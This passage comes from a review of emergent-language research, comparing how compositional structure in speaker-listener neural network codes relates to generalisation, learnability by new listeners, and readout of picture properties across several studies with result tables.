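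Their larger objection is that people can use a new word in many combinations after hearing it once or twice, but a random split doesn't test this ability. When networks train on a random 90% of 10,000 pairs, every value appears with about 90 partners, and the new pairs look much like the old ones. So Auersperger and Pecina kept the game with two attributes of 100 values but included the value 0 in only three training pairs: (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). They used the other 196 pairs containing a 0 as the hard test and kept an ordinary test set of new pairs without a 0.

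They suspected that standard recurrent networks couldn't pass the hard test whatever code they used. To check, they trained each network alone on hand-written compositional messages. The standard listener got the ordinary test right every time but averaged only 0.44 on the hard one, with large differences between runs. Shrinking its hidden layer from 500 units to 100 raised the average to 0.81. A listener with a modified attention mechanism, which lets a network focus on particular symbols in the message, scored 1.00. The standard listener's low score shows that compositional messages alone aren't enough to pass the hard test.

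They then trained both kinds of network on the full game, with 20 runs each.

| Average result | Standard networks | Attention-based networks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new pairs of familiar values | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Accuracy on new pairs with the rare value | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| Positional disentanglement | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Bag-of-symbols disentanglement | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| Topographic similarity | 0.53 | 0.83 |

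No run with low positional disentanglement and low topographic similarity did well on the hard test, and many runs that scored high on these measures failed it. Auersperger and Pecina conclude that compositionality is necessary but not sufficient for good generalisation, the reverse of the 2020 conclusion.

Accuracy on the hard test was usually near 0, just below 0.5 or just below 1, depending on whether the networks had learned the rare value in neither position, in one or in both. When the networks got the rare value wrong, they usually replaced it with the same other value, whatever it was paired with. A code that produces these errors has separate parts, but one of its words is missing or confused with another.

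The evidence that compositional messages are necessary for handling new combinations has two weaknesses. First, all the successful runs used attention-based networks, which also produced the more structured codes, so the architecture may have caused both the success and the structure. Second, Auersperger and Pecina computed the structure scores on messages for the hard test pairs, whereas Chaabouni and colleagues computed theirs on training inputs. A speaker that can't name the rare value consistently tends to score low on the test messages and also cause errors, so part of the link between structure and success may come from how Auersperger and Pecina measured structure.

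The two groups mostly disagree about which test should count as generalisation. Both found that standard networks with modest positional scores do well on a random split, and their results don't contradict each other. Auersperger and Pecina have the better argument if the aim is to imitate human language, where words are often rare, but the random split is a fair test if the aim is a working code for inputs that resemble the training data. Twenty runs of a single successful design can't settle whether structured codes beat unstructured ones on the hard test when the architecture is the same.

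### Learning an existing code

The clearest benefit of structure appears when a listener has to learn a code it did not help create. Chaabouni and colleagues ran 30 games with two attributes of 100 values each and kept the speaker-listener pairs that got at least 80% of new combinations right. They then froze each speaker and trained new listeners on its messages, using three listener designs with three random starts each. The designs were a GRU with the original 500 hidden units, a GRU with 50, and a feed-forward network that reads the whole message at once. The table gives rank correlations with the speaker's positional disentanglement, for three-symbol messages from a vocabulary of 100.

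| New listener | Correlation with learning speed | Correlation with accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| GRU, 500 units | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| GRU, 50 units | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Feed-forward network | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The other two structure scores gave almost the same correlations. The correlation held for most channel sizes but nearly disappeared for twelve-symbol messages from a vocabulary of 50.

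Structure hardly predicted how well the original pairs handled new combinations, but it strongly predicted how well newcomers did. This is probably because the original pairs had adapted to each other, while a newcomer has to learn the existing code. The 2020 researchers suggest that a compositional code may arise by chance and then survive because it is easier to pass on, which is the premise of iterated learning. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* describes a 2023 replication of a human language-learning study, in which human volunteers, small recurrent networks and the language model GPT-3 all learned and extended more compositional languages more easily.

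The best recent estimate of the benefit for networks that train together comes from Kaszyński, who did 80 runs with one speaker per ball and regularly reset listeners. Compositional codes emerged in 43 runs and not in the other 37. He had removed five of the 25 combinations of elasticity and friction from training, chosen so that each value of each property appeared in exactly one of them. On scenes with those combinations, the networks with compositional codes judged both properties correctly 79.3% of the time, compared with 75.9% for the others.

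The gap of 3.4 points is statistically significant (p = 0.011), but the groups overlap a good deal. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, a compositional run picked at random beats a holistic one about two times in three. Across all runs, positional disentanglement correlated with accuracy at 0.43, so it accounts for less than a fifth of its variation.

A control that sent one symbol from a vocabulary of 25, which allows the same number of messages but no separate parts, reached 71.2%. Moving from one symbol to two positions therefore helped more than moving from loosely to cleanly compositional messages.

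Kaszyński sorted these runs after training, so some other difference, such as a speaker that extracts the properties better, could have produced both the cleaner code and the higher accuracy. His comparison of training with and without resets does little to settle the cause. Resets produced many more compositional runs, but accuracy on new combinations averaged 77.7% either way. If a compositional code raises a run's accuracy by 3.4 points, the extra compositional runs would raise the average by only about 1.2 points, which a comparison with 20 runs on one side could easily miss.

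Resetting the listener brought much larger gains in the 2022 experiments of Rita and colleagues, but it also stopped the listener from memorising, so the gains may not be due to compositional structure.

### Reading properties from the code

When the inputs are pictures, researchers often ask whether the code is also useful for another task, such as naming the shape in a scene. Xu, Niethammer and Raffel (2022), in *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning*, compared a speaker-listener autoencoder with two continuous ones, the beta-VAE and the beta-TCVAE. To separate the properties of a picture, the beta-VAE limits how much information its hidden variables carry, and a number called beta sets the strength of this limit. The beta-TCVAE instead penalises statistical dependence between the variables.

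The pictures came from dSprites, a collection of simple white shapes, and from the photographs of a real robot arm in MPI3D. The procedure had four steps:

1. Split the pictures so that the test set, 90% of the total, contained only new combinations of familiar values.
2. Train each autoencoder to rebuild the other 10%, without any labels.
3. Freeze it and train a simple linear model to predict each property from its internal code, using between 100 and 1,000 labelled pictures.
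4. Test that model on the new combinations.

The linear models did poorly when they read the speaker's messages directly. They did much better with the features the listener computes after reading a message, which also worked better than the speaker's features. On dSprites with 100 or 500 labels, the listener's features beat every layer of both continuous autoencoders at predicting categories such as shape and quantities such as position. With 1,000 labels, no single layer of the continuous models did well at both. When Xu and colleagues halved the unlabelled training data for the robot-arm pictures, the speaker-listener system's lead over the plain autoencoder grew.

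The structure scores again did not predict how well models handled new combinations. A higher beta improved disentanglement scores but worsened predictions on new combinations, and the best continuous models were usually those with beta set to zero. Among the speaker-listener systems, topographic similarity correlated only weakly with accuracy, below 0.5. A code with seven positions and 100 symbols could have named every property of the robot-arm scenes in a fixed order, but the networks didn't learn such a code, and they generally did better with wider channels. Sending messages of fixed length made predictions worse, and choosing symbols without random sampling made them worse still. The discrete channel seems to have improved what the listener learned without making the messages orderly.

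Elberg and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2025 with Shapes3D and MPI3D and got mixed results. They trained a small readout model on 1,000 labelled pictures and tested it on new combinations. They describe this model as a linear probe in one place and a two-layer network in another. The table gives accuracy for categories and typical error (lower is better) for properties on a numerical scale.

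| Source of the code | Shapes3D accuracy | Shapes3D error | MPI3D accuracy | MPI3D error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta-VAE | 0.702 | 2.46 | 0.581 | 21.8 |
| Beta-TCVAE | 0.721 | 2.38 | 0.582 | 21.9 |
| Plain speaker-listener system | 0.343 | 3.17 | 0.529 | 16.0 |
| Their full training method | 0.453 | 2.93 | 0.542 | 14.8 |

On Shapes3D the continuous codes were far better, even though the discrete messages had more than twice their disentanglement score. On MPI3D the continuous codes were slightly better on categories, but their errors on the numerical properties were almost 50% larger than those of the discrete messages. Elberg and colleagues suggest that pixel values in MPI3D carry less information about those properties, which would hurt autoencoders that depend on pixel statistics.

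These figures contradict the 2022 result less than they seem to, because the 2025 readout model worked from the messages, which Xu and colleagues had found gave the worst readout results. Nobody has yet reported readout results from the listener's internal activations for the newer method. The full method beat the plain system in all four columns, and its messages were somewhat more structured. That fits the claim that structure helps, but the method also changed how the networks trained, which could also explain the gain, and the fall in reconstruction accuracy on MPI3D makes the result harder to interpret.

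### When the test needs a longer description

All these tests keep the number of properties fixed. A new combination still has one colour and one shape, so a message of the usual length can describe it. Samiei, Jamalkhah and Soleymani Baghshah (2026), in *Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts*, study inputs that need longer messages. They call the link between compositional structure and generalisation contested. They trained networks on pictures of one shape or digit, then tested them on pictures of two. Speakers trained with REINFORCE lost accuracy on these pictures, and also on photographs when the wrong candidates came from the same category as the target.

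A perfectly compositional code can fail in the same way. A speaker with one position for colour and one for shape can send "red square" for a picture of a red square beside a blue circle, but it has no position left for the circle, so the message also fits a red square beside a green triangle. Human speakers add another phrase, but a speaker network that has never needed one has had no training in adding it, even if its channel has room.

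Samiei and colleagues let the speaker adjust after training. The speaker first learns by describing inputs to itself, so it has its own module for reading messages. At test time it uses this module to check whether a draft message picks out the target among the candidates, and it updates the part that writes messages until the draft improves. The listener stays fixed and sends nothing back. Accuracy rose consistently on the harder tests, and the speaker sent more descriptive messages when the pictures needed them. The speaker's reading module only approximates the real listener, so a message that passes the check can still fail.
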